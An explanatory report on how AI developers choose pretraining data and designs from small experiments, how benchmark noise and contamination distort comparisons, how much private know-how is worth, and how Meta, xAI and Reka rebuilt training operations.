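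Magnusson and colleagues tried eight methods of extrapolating from models of several sizes, and none led to better decisions than testing at one size with the same amount of computation. But a test at one size can't show whether one collection of data will overtake another as models grow. The curves in their experiments crossed often, though it was hard to tell real crossovers from noise.

The experimental set-up can also make the worse dataset look better. Researchers normally train all their small models with the same learning rate to keep the comparison fair, but the result can depend on which rate they choose. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared a well-known collection of web text with a version that had more of the repetitive text removed. The original gave better results at one common learning rate and worse results at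 another that was slightly higher.

They explain this with an approximation. One training step with learning rate η changes the test loss by about −aη + bη², where a measures how well the step points towards lower test loss and b depends on the curvature of the loss in that direction. Suppose a is 1 and b is 4 for dataset A, and a is 0.9 and b is 2 for dataset B. At a learning rate of 0.01, the loss falls by 0.0096 with A and 0.0088 with B, so A is better. At 0.1, it falls by 0.06 with A and 0.07 with B, so B is better.

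Engineers tune a large model's learning rate to its training data, so the best dataset is the one that performs best after tuning. Wang and colleagues ran more than 20,000 training runs on 23 datasets to find out how small models could predict which dataset that would be. At the usual learning rates, the rank correlation between small and large models was below 0.75 (a value of 1 means they ranked the datasets in the same order). At rates below 0.0001, it rose above 0.92. They therefore advise training test models at a rate far too low to produce a good model. Few people would guess this rule, but it can be stated in one sentence and is easy to follow.

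The large models in these studies had at most about a billion parameters. Microsoft's main run used roughly 9,000 times as much computation as the largest runs in DataDecide, and the ranking can still change between those scales. Microsoft AI reports that, for an earlier generation of its models, it prepared one mixture that was about half code and another with extra science and mathematics. In models with 5 billion parameters in use, the science mixture did better on a science test, as expected. The company then trained a larger model on each mixture, with 23 billion parameters in use, for about 20 trillion tokens. The science mixture led at first, but halfway through the run the code mixture overtook it on the same test.

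The engineers suspect the cause was two sources that made up 11.8% of the science mixture but 0.3% of the other. The texts in these sources were good but resembled one another, which may have helped a small model more than a large one. The engineers report no experiment that isolates this cause. The two runs together took almost 90% as much computation as the main pretraining of the final model, so very few developers could have made this discovery. Microsoft AI afterwards compared mixtures at several sizes instead of one, and in its last check before the final run, the same mixture was best at every size tested.

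### Telling a gain from noise

Two models can score differently on a benchmark even if neither is better. In DataDecide, changing only the random seed could move a billion-parameter model's score by around two percentage points. Scores also vary between checkpoints of a single training run. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) followed a billion-parameter model through its last 30 checkpoints, and the model's score on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, varied over a range of 1.7 points. A one-point gain on that benchmark would therefore be very weak evidence of a better model.

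Heineman and colleagues found a way to tell in advance which benchmarks are trustworthy. They measure signal as the gap between the best and worst scores in a group of comparable models, and noise as the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few checkpoints. They divide both by the average score to make benchmarks comparable. If a group of models scores between 40% and 46% and the noise is half a point, the ratio of signal to noise is about 12. With three points of noise, it is 2. This ratio has a correlation of 0.79 with how often experiments on small models identify the right dataset, while signal or noise alone is a poor predictor.

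The same work describes several ways to improve a benchmark. Averaging a model's last few checkpoints helps a little. Dropping the noisiest parts of the benchmark can help more. On MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, using only 16 subjects led to better decisions than using all of them. A third way is to record the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, instead of whether it gives that answer. Small models fail most programming problems, so their scores are close to zero whatever data they were trained on, but the probabilities still differ. With this change, experiments on models of 150 million parameters identified the better dataset for the programming benchmark HumanEval in 96% of pairs, up from 74%.

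Magnusson and colleagues found that, in mathematics, probabilities in small models predicted the probabilities that large models gave to correct answers, but not how many problems the large models would solve. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) also warns that tiny models become inaccurate guides for mathematics and code, because they have trained too little to do either. Mid-sized models work better, but many research institutes can't afford them.

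Formatting can mislead people too. Some benchmarks require the final answer in a particular kind of box, and one mixes Windows and Unix line endings. A model may then score better because its training data happened to contain the right format. Microsoft AI says it found such effects in many of its experiments and that they could mislead even experienced researchers. It now relies mainly on model probabilities, measured on nearly 40 tests of its own.

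### When a benchmark stops measuring its subject

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source software projects. A model has to change the code so that it passes tests the model can't see. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 from 1,699 candidates, after three software engineers had reviewed each one, and it became a standard measure of coding ability. The best score then rose from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months. The standard error of a score near 80% is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 points, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance, but the standard error doesn't measure the quality of the problems.

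In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the reasons. Engineers audited 138 problems that OpenAI's older model o3 could not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six people reviewing each problem. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name not given in the problem description, so correct solutions that used another name failed. Other tests checked for features that the descriptions didn't mention.

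Those 82 problems make up 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score 84%, so the best models had little room left to improve by solving more sound problems.

Models could still improve their scores by memorizing the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning mentioned a setting from the release notes of a later version of the software. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems, and all three could reproduce parts of the problem texts or the original fixes. The presence of test material in training data is called contamination. Because faulty tests lower scores and contamination raises them, nobody could tell from a rising score how much coding ability had improved.

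OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement after checking it for contamination and finding much less. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes OpenAI's later audit of the tests, in which it estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some tests were again too strict, while others were so lax that incomplete solutions passed. OpenAI had published a list of these faults not long before, but it still needed a separate audit to find them in SWE-Bench Pro. By then, the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

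AI agents now do part of that audit. They inspected the suspicious tasks, ran the tests and looked at failed attempts, and after a researcher's review, 200 of the 731 tasks were marked as broken. Engineers working separately marked 249. OpenAI says such flaws have become easier to find because models can do much of the checking.

Contamination also distorts the choice of data. Microsoft AI noticed that some data meant to improve coding also improved its models' scores on obscure trivia, which made sense only if the data contained the trivia benchmark's questions. Its software removes text that closely matches known benchmarks, but the company admits that it misses some. Developers can also generate training data that resembles a benchmark's questions in type and format without copying them. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, an opinion essay, blames this for models that score well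 but disappoint users.

### When a small gain justifies a change

Once a gain looks real, the developer has to decide whether to change the main run because of it. Microsoft AI converts every gain into a saving in computation. It first trains its existing design in several sizes and fits a scaling law:

L = A × C^(−α) + E

L is the loss, C is the training compute, E is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, and A and α are fitted numbers. Suppose a new design reaches some loss with compute C′. The engineers read off the curve how much compute the old design would need to reach the same loss, and divide that by C′. They call this ratio the efficiency gain, so a value of 1.3 means the old design would need 30% more compute.

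Differences in loss that look negligible can correspond to a lot of computation. If α is 0.1, cutting the removable part of the loss by 1% takes 0.99^(−10), or about 1.11, times as much computation.

Microsoft AI checks whether a gain holds up as models get larger, because many gains shrink. It also has to choose whether to compare designs by the amount of computation they use or by the time they take on its chips. In its models, some layers contain hundreds of "experts", small networks, only a few of which process each token. An alternative design with experts in every layer was 3% better than the one the company kept when measured by computation, but about 22% slower when measured by time. Microsoft AI uses computation for most comparisons because engineers have spent years speeding up the established designs, and a new one looks slow until they have done the same work on it. Someone has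 to judge whether a slow design is worth that effort.

The gains from successive accepted changes multiply. Microsoft AI reports efficiency gains of 1.00, 1.40, 1.69 and 1.69 for four successive generations of its design, relative to the first. The first change raised efficiency by 40% and the second by another 21%, while the last, which mainly made the model bigger, added nothing. The same changes also reduced how fully the chips were used. The third generation at first ran at 16% of the chips' theoretical speed, down from 22%, and further engineering brought that back to 20%. Measured in chip time, the improvement from the first generation to the third was therefore about 1.69 × 16/22 = 1.23 before that engineering and 1.54 after it.

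To estimate how much good judgment matters, suppose a team makes 18 choices between two options, and the better option always gives a 3% gain. If the team chooses correctly every time, the gains compound to 70% (1.03¹⁸ ≈ 1.70). If it is right 14 times, close to the success rate in DataDecide, it gains 51%. Real mistakes would probably reduce the gain by less, since rankings from small models are most likely to be wrong when two options are nearly equal.

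A developer that halted work would keep its files and the gains it had already made, but it would be slower to find new gains if the people who could tell good experiments from bad had left.

### What is now procedure, and what small runs can't show

A new team could take the method of searching for a data mixture, the learning rate for test models and the signal-to-noise calculation from published work, but it would still have to decide what to aim for. Microsoft AI gave coding half the weight in its overall score, science and mathematics 17.5% each, general knowledge 10% and other languages 5%. Those weights depend on what the company wants to sell, so no experiment can determine them. The search based on them produced a mixture with 55% code. Teams also differ on how often to repeat data, with Chen and colleagues using four passes in their main tests and Microsoft AI allowing eight.

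Interpreting an experiment also takes knowledge of how the data were prepared. When the same document appears in two of Microsoft AI's datasets, the software keeps it only in the higher-ranked one. If engineers expand one dataset, a lower-ranked one may therefore lose documents and seem less useful, even though nobody edited it. The company has now published a warning about this, but each developer's software will have its own quirks that can distort results.

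Some problems do not appear in small runs. Microsoft AI's final run went through its 300 billion tokens of mathematics about five times. A test model trained on 3 billion tokens is never trained on most of that text, so it can't show the effect of a fifth pass. Microsoft AI therefore shrinks the datasets for its test models so that these models repeat text as often as the large model will. Wang and colleagues tested only training without repetition and describe extending their work to repeated data as an open problem.

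Small runs also stop before post-training. Microsoft AI found that reinforcement learning gave better results if the learning rate fell less than usual during pretraining, which the pretraining loss alone would not have shown. Other problems come from scale, such as SmolLM3's duplicated random seeds. Microsoft AI had trained thousands of smaller models, but its main run still had several early loss spikes, which coincided with too many tokens going to a few experts. The loss recovered each time without intervention.

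If a halt allowed small experiments, people could keep practising much of this craft. Training one of Chen and colleagues' test models takes about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations, roughly ten million times fewer than Microsoft AI's main run. But people learn whether their small experiments were right only when someone trains the large model. Microsoft AI's engineers trusted the ranking from their small models until the results of a 20-trillion-token run contradicted it. Nobody would do such a run during a halt, so a team could refine its methods for years without noticing that those methods favoured the wrong data.

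## Statistical estimates of what private know-how is worth

Outsiders can't watch a company choose its data or judge its experiments, but they can compare the resulting models. If two companies use the same amount of computation and one gets a better model, that company has something the other lacks. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) used this idea in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* to estimate what private technique is worth at ten large developers.

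### The data and the equation

The three MIT researchers collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, most of them from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face. For each model they recorded its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and calculated its training computation as 6 × N × D. The owners of the largest closed models don't publish N or D, so for 16 models the researchers used a website's estimates, which they consider very uncertain.

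They then fitted this equation:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + remainder

Here y is the score, corrected for lucky guesses, and C is the computation. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which can keep rising as the score approaches 100%. β is estimated at 0.79, so ten times as much computation adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which would raise a score of 30%, for example, to about 49%. The period term is the same for all models released at about the same time and represents progress shared by all developers. The developer term is the same for all of one company's models, and the remainder is specific to each model.

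The formula M = 10^(term/β) converts any of these terms into a multiple of computation. The period term for the last nine months of the data is 0.69, and 10^(0.69/0.79) is about 7.5. A developer in early 2023 would therefore have needed about 7.5 times as much computation to reach the same score.

### How much computation explains

Mertens and colleagues add the factors to the equation in every possible order and average how much each one improves the fit. Across all 809 models, computation explains 32% of the variation in scores, the developer's identity up to 18%, and shared progress a few per cent. The remaining 47% is specific to individual models. Among the ten large developers, the developer's identity explains as much as 34% in some comparisons.

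The headline result, that computation explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier, comes from a different calculation that uses only two models: Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best at the start of the period, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best at the end. Computation makes up 77% of the first model's predicted performance and 88% of the second's. The log-odds rose by 2.5 from the first model to the second. Computation contributed +2.9, shared progress +0.7, the change of developer +0.3 and the remainder −1.3, because GPT-4.5 used its computation relatively inefficiently.

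This assumes that GPT-4.5 took almost 5,000 times as much computation as Llama 2 70B, as the website estimates. If the true figure were a tenth of that and β stayed the same, computation would still account for 2.1 of the 2.5.

The researchers also repeated the analysis without the estimated models, but this check is weaker than it looks. They put the training of the best remaining model, DeepSeek-V3, which scored 73%, at 10^25.8 operations. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, that implies about 700 billion parameters, close to the model's total of 671 billion. But the calculation should count only the 37 billion parameters in use at any one moment, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, gives a similar figure of 4 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built on V3.

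On that count, DeepSeek-V3 used only about four times as much computation as Llama 2 70B. The equation predicts that this would raise the score from 30% to 41%, so most of the rise to 73% must have come from better methods and data. A developer might therefore get near the frontier through skill, even if computation explains most of GPT-4.5's lead over Llama 2.

Private technique matters more for small models. Google's Flan-UL2, an early model to pass 15% on the exam, took 10^23.1 operations to train. By the end of the period, Nvidia's Minitron 4B passed 15% with 10^21.4, about 50 times fewer. Mertens and colleagues attribute the saving about equally to shared progress and to the developer. However, Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model and training the result to imitate it. The count seems to leave out the larger model's training, since 10^21.4 operations are enough for only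 about 100 billion tokens, so part of the saving may be an accounting effect.

### Differences between companies and within them

The table shows how efficiently each developer used computation compared with small developers. The ranges are based on the published standard errors but leave out uncertainty in β, so they are somewhat too narrow.

| Developer | Efficiency factor | Approximate 95% range |
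|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61 | 41–92 |
| Microsoft | 60 | 37–99 |
| 01.AI | 23 | 9–57 |
| xAI | 13 | 0.2–950 |
| OpenAI | 10 | 0.2–550 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 0.2–380 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 7 | 2–22 |
| Google | 6 | 2–19 |
| Meta | 5 | 1–23 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 0.6–8 |

The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, whose know-how a halt would put at risk, are almost useless, so the factor of 61 is weaker evidence of private skill than it seems. DeepSeek's low factor is also doubtful, because the count of DeepSeek-V3's parameters makes the company look less efficient than it was.

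Models from the same company differ almost as much. After allowing for date and computation, a model at the 90th percentile used its computation 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. On a mathematics benchmark the gap was 186-fold. Changes in a company's staff and secrets over two years can hardly explain gaps this large. Some of the spread must come from specialised models, such as coding models that do poorly on a general exam, and some from errors in the estimates of computation. The rest suggests that developers can't reliably repeat their best work even while they are actively training models.

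### What a developer effect contains

Mertens and colleagues define the developer's advantage broadly, to include datasets, fine-tuning methods, the use of stronger models as teachers, and good engineering. A halt in work would mainly threaten the engineering, since datasets and teacher models are stored files.

A model's familiarity with the test can also make its developer look more efficient than it is. 01.AI has the third-highest factor in the table, but according to *The best Chinese LLMs offer*, its Yi model did worse on fresh data.

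For these reasons the developer effect overstates tacit knowledge, but it also misses some, because the regression counts skill at running a large cluster as computation. Suppose two companies own the same chips. One trains usefully for 90% of the time at 20% of the chips' theoretical speed. The other trains usefully for 55% of the time, as Meta's OPT-175B team did, at 16% of the theoretical speed. The first company gets about twice as much computation out of its chips, and the regression attributes its better score to scale. A company that can't keep 16,000 chips working together will appear in the data only as the developer of a small model, if it appears at all.

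Comparing developers also can't reveal know-how that they all have. If every large company knows how to handle a diverging training run, that knowledge gives none of them a measurable lead. But a halt would stop all of them at once, and they could all lose it. Some of the 7.5-fold shared progress may come from such unwritten know-how, though much of it is recorded in papers and code.

Finally, the data end in March 2025 and leave out ten reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers have since put much more effort into the reinforcement learning that produces such models. Mertens and colleagues report that when the ten are included, frontier progress depends less on scale, although scale remains the largest factor.

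### How far behind the followers are

If private technique were hard to acquire, followers would stay far behind the leaders. One measure of that gap is how long the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, lag behind the best closed ones.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days between a closed model first reaching its score and the public release of its weights. The lag was 64 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model in early December 2026, and 175 days for Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model. It had been 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 and 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, so these releases show no steady trend.

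Average lags are a little longer. Epoch AI found a lag of four months for open-weight models since January 2026, after an earlier estimate of three months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models, both open and closed, have trailed US models by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months.

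Estimates disagree partly because they define the lag differently, as scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Suppose the leaders reach a score of 100 in January and 110 in May, and a follower reaches 105 in July. The lag is two months if measured from the leading model with the next higher score, six months if measured from the one with the next lower score, and four months if measured from a line drawn through the leaders' scores. Raschka measures from the model above, which tends to make the lag look short.

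The choice of tests matters more. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro and found it about eight months behind. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek had chosen for its own report, the lag was about two months. In one mathematics contest the model scored 97%, compared with 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also finds a longer lag for hacking and defence than Epoch AI's general index shows. Trends over several years are harder still to measure, since every benchmark suits the models of its own era, as Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*

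These lags measure how far followers are behind the leader, which can be shorter than the time needed to rebuild from scratch. If two companies each need a year to develop a model and the second starts four months after the first, the second is four months behind, but a company that had to start again would still need the whole year. Followers have also been training models all along, so their lags are evidence only of how fast people catch up while they are in practice.

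### Computation, copying or skill

Followers keep up with far fewer chips. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computation in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold a year. If a follower's training runs also used a tenth as much computation as the leader's and never grew, the follower would need about 2.1 years (log 10 / log 3) to reach the leader's level through this progress alone. The measured lags are mostly well under a year, so something else must also be helping followers catch up.

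Epoch AI doubts that the followers simply have better ideas. Richer companies can run more experiments, and OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for prices.

Reimplementing other people's methods helps more. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several rivals released their own within months. Little information was public in either case, so much of the help may have come from knowing that the result was possible. But MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more computation on experiments than on their final training runs, so they evidently have to work out a lot for themselves.

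Developers behind the leaders can also train on the leaders' outputs. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its model Claude. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens this way, and that about 4 billion are enough to pass on much of DeepSeek-R1's ability. It guesses that the practice cuts the computation needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Smaller copies perform worse. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, while a copy with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. A developer that wants strong reasoning in many areas probably also has to run its own reinforcement learning.

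The followers don't publish enough to show how much of their catching up is copying and how much is skill, so any estimate of the split is a matter of judgment. Mozilla examined 16 notable open-weight releases and found that none came with its full data recipe.

Copying is the more reassuring explanation if work stops, because a company that resumed could train on the outputs of its own best stored model, with no rival to block its access. Everyone would also already know what is possible. Both advantages would help the company return to the old frontier sooner, but if it got there by copying, it might not know how to go further.

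### What it takes to find a method again

Barnett offers a way to estimate how much computation a team would need to rediscover lost methods. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 and, for each one, added up the computation in the experiments that first introduced it. The Transformer took 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single machine with eight chips. A method of predicting several tokens at once took the most computation, almost ten thousand times as much as the Transformer. About half of the innovations needed no more computation than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and about half could have been developed on eight Nvidia H100 chips.

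Repeating all of the experiments would take about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations, or roughly 15% of the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Barnett warns that his figures leave out failed experiments and much of the later work that showed the methods still helped in large models. Someone relearning a published method can skip most of the failed experiments its discoverer had to run, but a team that has lost its unpublished notes on what failed may repeat some of them. The computation used to develop new methods also grew about 2.5-fold a year, and if that continued, the typical innovation of 2028 would take about 10²⁴ operations.

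A team can misjudge methods as well as data from small experiments. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) separates innovations that help at any scale from those that help mainly in large models. In its tests with small models, the innovations that help at any scale together cut the computation needed by a factor of up to 3.5. Epoch AI gives multi-query attention as an example of the other kind. It reduces memory use by letting attention heads share keys and values. When it appeared in 2019, researchers tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a problem, and its value became clear only as models grew. A team that still had the papers would know this, but a team testing new ideas on a few chips during a halt might discard one that would help large models.

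The methods for spreading a training run over many chips are the hardest to rediscover on small equipment. Of the nine that Barnett lists, seven were developed on more hardware than the equivalent of eight H100s. Narayanan and colleagues' method of combining several kinds of parallelism needed hardly any computation, since it doesn't change the mathematics of training, but they tested it on a cluster with the capacity of about 480 H100s. A limit on the number of chips would stop such work, while a limit on total operations would barely affect it. Running large clusters is also the skill that engineers would practice least under a limit on chips, and the regression counts that skill as computation.

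## Laboratories that started late or started again

Several companies have built or rebuilt a training operation while their rivals kept working. The dates in their histories help show how long this takes, which is hard to tell from statistics expressed only as multiples of computation. Meta's history is the most useful because, within about a year, the company hired new research leaders, rewrote its training software and published a measure of how much its methods had improved.

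### How Llama 4 went wrong

Meta's Llama 3 models were the best open-weight models when they came out in 2024. Llama 4 followed in April 2025, and most reviewers thought it was a dud. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, writes that Meta later admitted raising Llama 4's benchmark scores by testing specialised versions it never released.

Meta abandoned Behemoth, the largest version of Llama 4, because it performed poorly. According to Lockwood's notes in *Llama 4*, the company trained it on 32,000 chips and more than 30 trillion tokens, with 288 billion parameters in use at any one moment. Training therefore took at least 6 × 288 billion × 30 trillion, or about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. This is five times as many as DeepSeek later used for V4-Pro, so Meta didn't fail for lack of computation.

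*Meta Superintelligence* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025) reconstructs what happened in detail, but it is an outside account from the research firm SemiAnalysis.

The attention mechanism was part of the trouble. Ordinary attention compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the work. Meta cut texts into blocks and, in most layers, compared tokens only within their own block. For a text of 32,000 tokens in four blocks, this takes a quarter of the work. But in those layers the first token of a block can't draw on anything before it, so the model struggles with reasoning that runs past the end of a block. Patel and colleagues believe Meta lacked the tests on long texts that would have exposed this.

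Meta also changed how it assigned tokens to the experts within a layer. Usually each token goes to the experts that score highest for it, which can leave some experts overloaded and others barely trained. Meta at first did the reverse, giving each expert the tokens that scored highest for that expert. With 16 experts, 128,000 tokens in a batch and an average of one expert per token, every expert gets exactly 8,000 tokens, and the chips share the work evenly. This method doesn't work when people use the model, because the model then writes one token at a time and there are no later tokens to compare. Developers who train this way normally switch to the usual method before they finish. Meta switched partway through the run, and the model was clearly worse than one trained the usual way from the start.

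Meta also changed the data during the run, replacing public web data with text from its own crawler. The team struggled to clean and deduplicate the text because they had never tried this at that scale. Meanwhile, researchers disagreed about which direction to take, no leader resolved the disagreement, and some design choices went into the model without proper ablations.

Meta seems mainly to have lost the habit of insisting that a change be tested before it is adopted. Such testing is standard practice, not a secret, and Meta had done it for Llama 3. The habit is collective knowledge that no single engineer carries. Staff losses may have contributed. Business Insider found that 11 people credited on the original Llama paper had left by May 2025, after an average of more than five years at Meta. But some had left as early as January 2023, and Llama 3 succeeded without them.

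Laboratories that train models continuously make similar mistakes. While preparing GPT-4.5, OpenAI used its own private code to test whether its models could handle code they had never seen. The results looked promising until the engineers realised mid-run that parts of that code had been copied from public sources and were in the training data.

### What Meta rebuilt, kept and hired

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Jackson (2025), in *Meta's New Superintelligence Division*, lists the first eleven researchers the unit recruited from other companies: seven from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, one from Anthropic and one from the start-up Sesame. Patel and colleagues put the typical offer at $200 million over four years.

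The unit released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026. Meta says in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) that it spent nine months rebuilding its pretraining software, with changes to the model's design, the optimizer and the choice of data. By a scaling-law comparison like Microsoft AI's, the new methods needed less than a tenth as much computation as Llama 4 Maverick, the mid-sized Llama 4 model. The Next Web's *Meta's Muse Spark is here* (2026) attributes this saving to a penalty on long reasoning, but Meta describes that penalty as part of reinforcement learning, a separate stage from pretraining.

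Maverick was an easy model to beat, so Meta's tenfold improvement over it needs a second comparison. The start-up Magic, in a post on its own methods, estimates that Muse Spark is 3.3 times as efficient as Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in July 2025, just as Meta's rebuild began. If both figures are right, Kimi K2 was already about three times as efficient as Maverick, and roughly half of Meta's improvement, on a logarithmic scale, was catching up with a model whose technical report was public. The remaining factor of 3.3 is still a good result for nine months, since at the usual rate of threefold a year, methods would have improved by a factor of about 2.3.

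According to an internal memo reported by The Decoder, the new model was also a hundred times as efficient as Behemoth. If that figure is literally true, the new methods would have reached Behemoth's level with about 5 × 10²³ operations, which many companies could afford. The memo also implies that Behemoth was ten times less efficient than Maverick, but the comparison is unfair because Meta trained Maverick partly to imitate Behemoth. The memo's figure for Maverick probably leaves out the computation used to train Behemoth.

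*Life After Llama* reports that Muse Spark came fourth with 52 points on the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis calculates from several benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 each scored 57, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53. Muse Spark was further behind in coding, where it scored 47 and GPT-5.4 scored 57. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, it scored 42.5, while Gemini and GPT-5.4 scored about 76. It did best where Meta had gathered special data. More than 1,000 physicians helped prepare its medical training material, and it beat every rival on a hard set of health questions.

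Meta kept much of its operation, including its data centres and advertising income. It planned to spend between $115 billion and $135 billion on capital projects in 2026. Its infrastructure engineers kept developing ways to train on 100,000 chips during the same months. Wang spoke of "new infrastructure" as well as a new design, so some of the cluster software probably changed, but the new researchers didn't have to learn from scratch how to keep tens of thousands of chips working together.

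Meta followed its first release with Muse Spark 1.1 in July 2026. Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues tried it before release and, in *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (2026), judged it about level with Claude Opus 4.6, which was by then several months old. They didn't expect Meta to catch up with Anthropic or OpenAI before the end of the year. On 12 October Meta released a larger model, for which Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) reports state-of-the-art results on personal and professional tasks for AI agents. Meta had taken nine months to produce a competitive model and about fifteen to claim a lead on such a broad range of tasks.

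### xAI after its founders left

xAI lost its most senior people but kept its machines. Elon Musk founded it in 2023 with eleven others, who between them had worked at Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. By early 2025 it had trained Grok 3, which used about as much computation as the leading models of the time. It also built Colossus, a cluster with more than 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, bought xAI in February 2026, and most of the remaining founders left in the following weeks. In March, Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it (Fortune, 2026). The last two founders had left by the end of that month, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026). One of them was Manuel Kroiss, who had led pretraining. The article concluded that no amount of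 money could rebuild a research culture once the people who created it had left.

Less than five months later, the company, now called SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.6. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 61 points, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and two points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5. An earlier version, Grok 4.3, had scored 38.

This is the closest AI has come to an experiment in which a company loses its senior staff and keeps everything else, and it suggests that such a loss delays work by months at most. But the founders were a small part of the staff, and the engineers below them may have held much of the practical knowledge. Grok 4.6 also built on an existing model. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) explains that the engineers trained the previous model for longer, using a dataset generated by AI. People who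 had since left may have started the original pretraining.

Musk had admitted that Grok was behind in coding, and The Decoder's *Elon Musk admits xAI "was not built right first time around"* reports that xAI also hired two senior staff from Cursor, which makes AI coding tools. xAI later agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion. Not everyone accepts that the gap has closed. A fund manager told Axios for *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) that neither SpaceXAI nor Meta had caught up with OpenAI or Anthropic, and that both of those rivals had stronger models they had not released.

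### Experienced people without their old tools

Yi Tay's start-up Reka had the opposite problem, with an experienced team but none of Google's software or machines. Tay had co-led work on Google's PaLM 2 model (Latent Space, *The 10,000x Yolo Researcher Metagame*), and several colleagues also came from large laboratories. *Training great LLMs entirely from ground up in the wilderness* (Tay, 2024) describes what they could still do and what they had to relearn.

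A large company would choose a design by testing its options at several model sizes and keeping the best, but Reka couldn't afford that. Its engineers ran a handful of short experiments, changed many things at once and relied on instinct for the rest. Tay thinks this instinct, built up over years at other companies, is probably the simplest explanation for how they trained good models in so few attempts.

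The Reka team's knowledge of machines was much less useful. At Google, Tay had accidentally left a model with 20 billion parameters training for a month, and the run never failed. Reka rented clusters of hundreds to thousands of Nvidia chips from several suppliers, and some clusters broke down every few hours. Others had file systems so slow that saving a checkpoint could time out. Suppliers could deliver months late, and some accidentally deleted checkpoints. Tay had never used Nvidia's software, and his favourite Google code had little support outside the company. The team had to build its own monitoring and checkpointing tools and install its own file system.

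Reka still matched GPT-3.5 and Google's Gemini Pro in less than a year. By then GPT-3.5 was more than a year old and OpenAI had released GPT-4, so Reka had matched an earlier state of the art. Tay went back to Google DeepMind after a year and a half. In *Returning to Google DeepMind*, he lists using outside infrastructure among the things he learned.

Magic, a start-up that works on AI for programming, needed longer. In late 2024 it trained a small model designed for very long texts and then tried to scale up. According to Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), those attempts "kept blowing up in a wide variety of ways". The engineers decided to make training stable before looking for improvements. They worked above all on finding bugs, but also on smooth convergence, low-precision arithmetic that was as good as full precision, reliable machines, and rules for changing the settings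 as the model grew.

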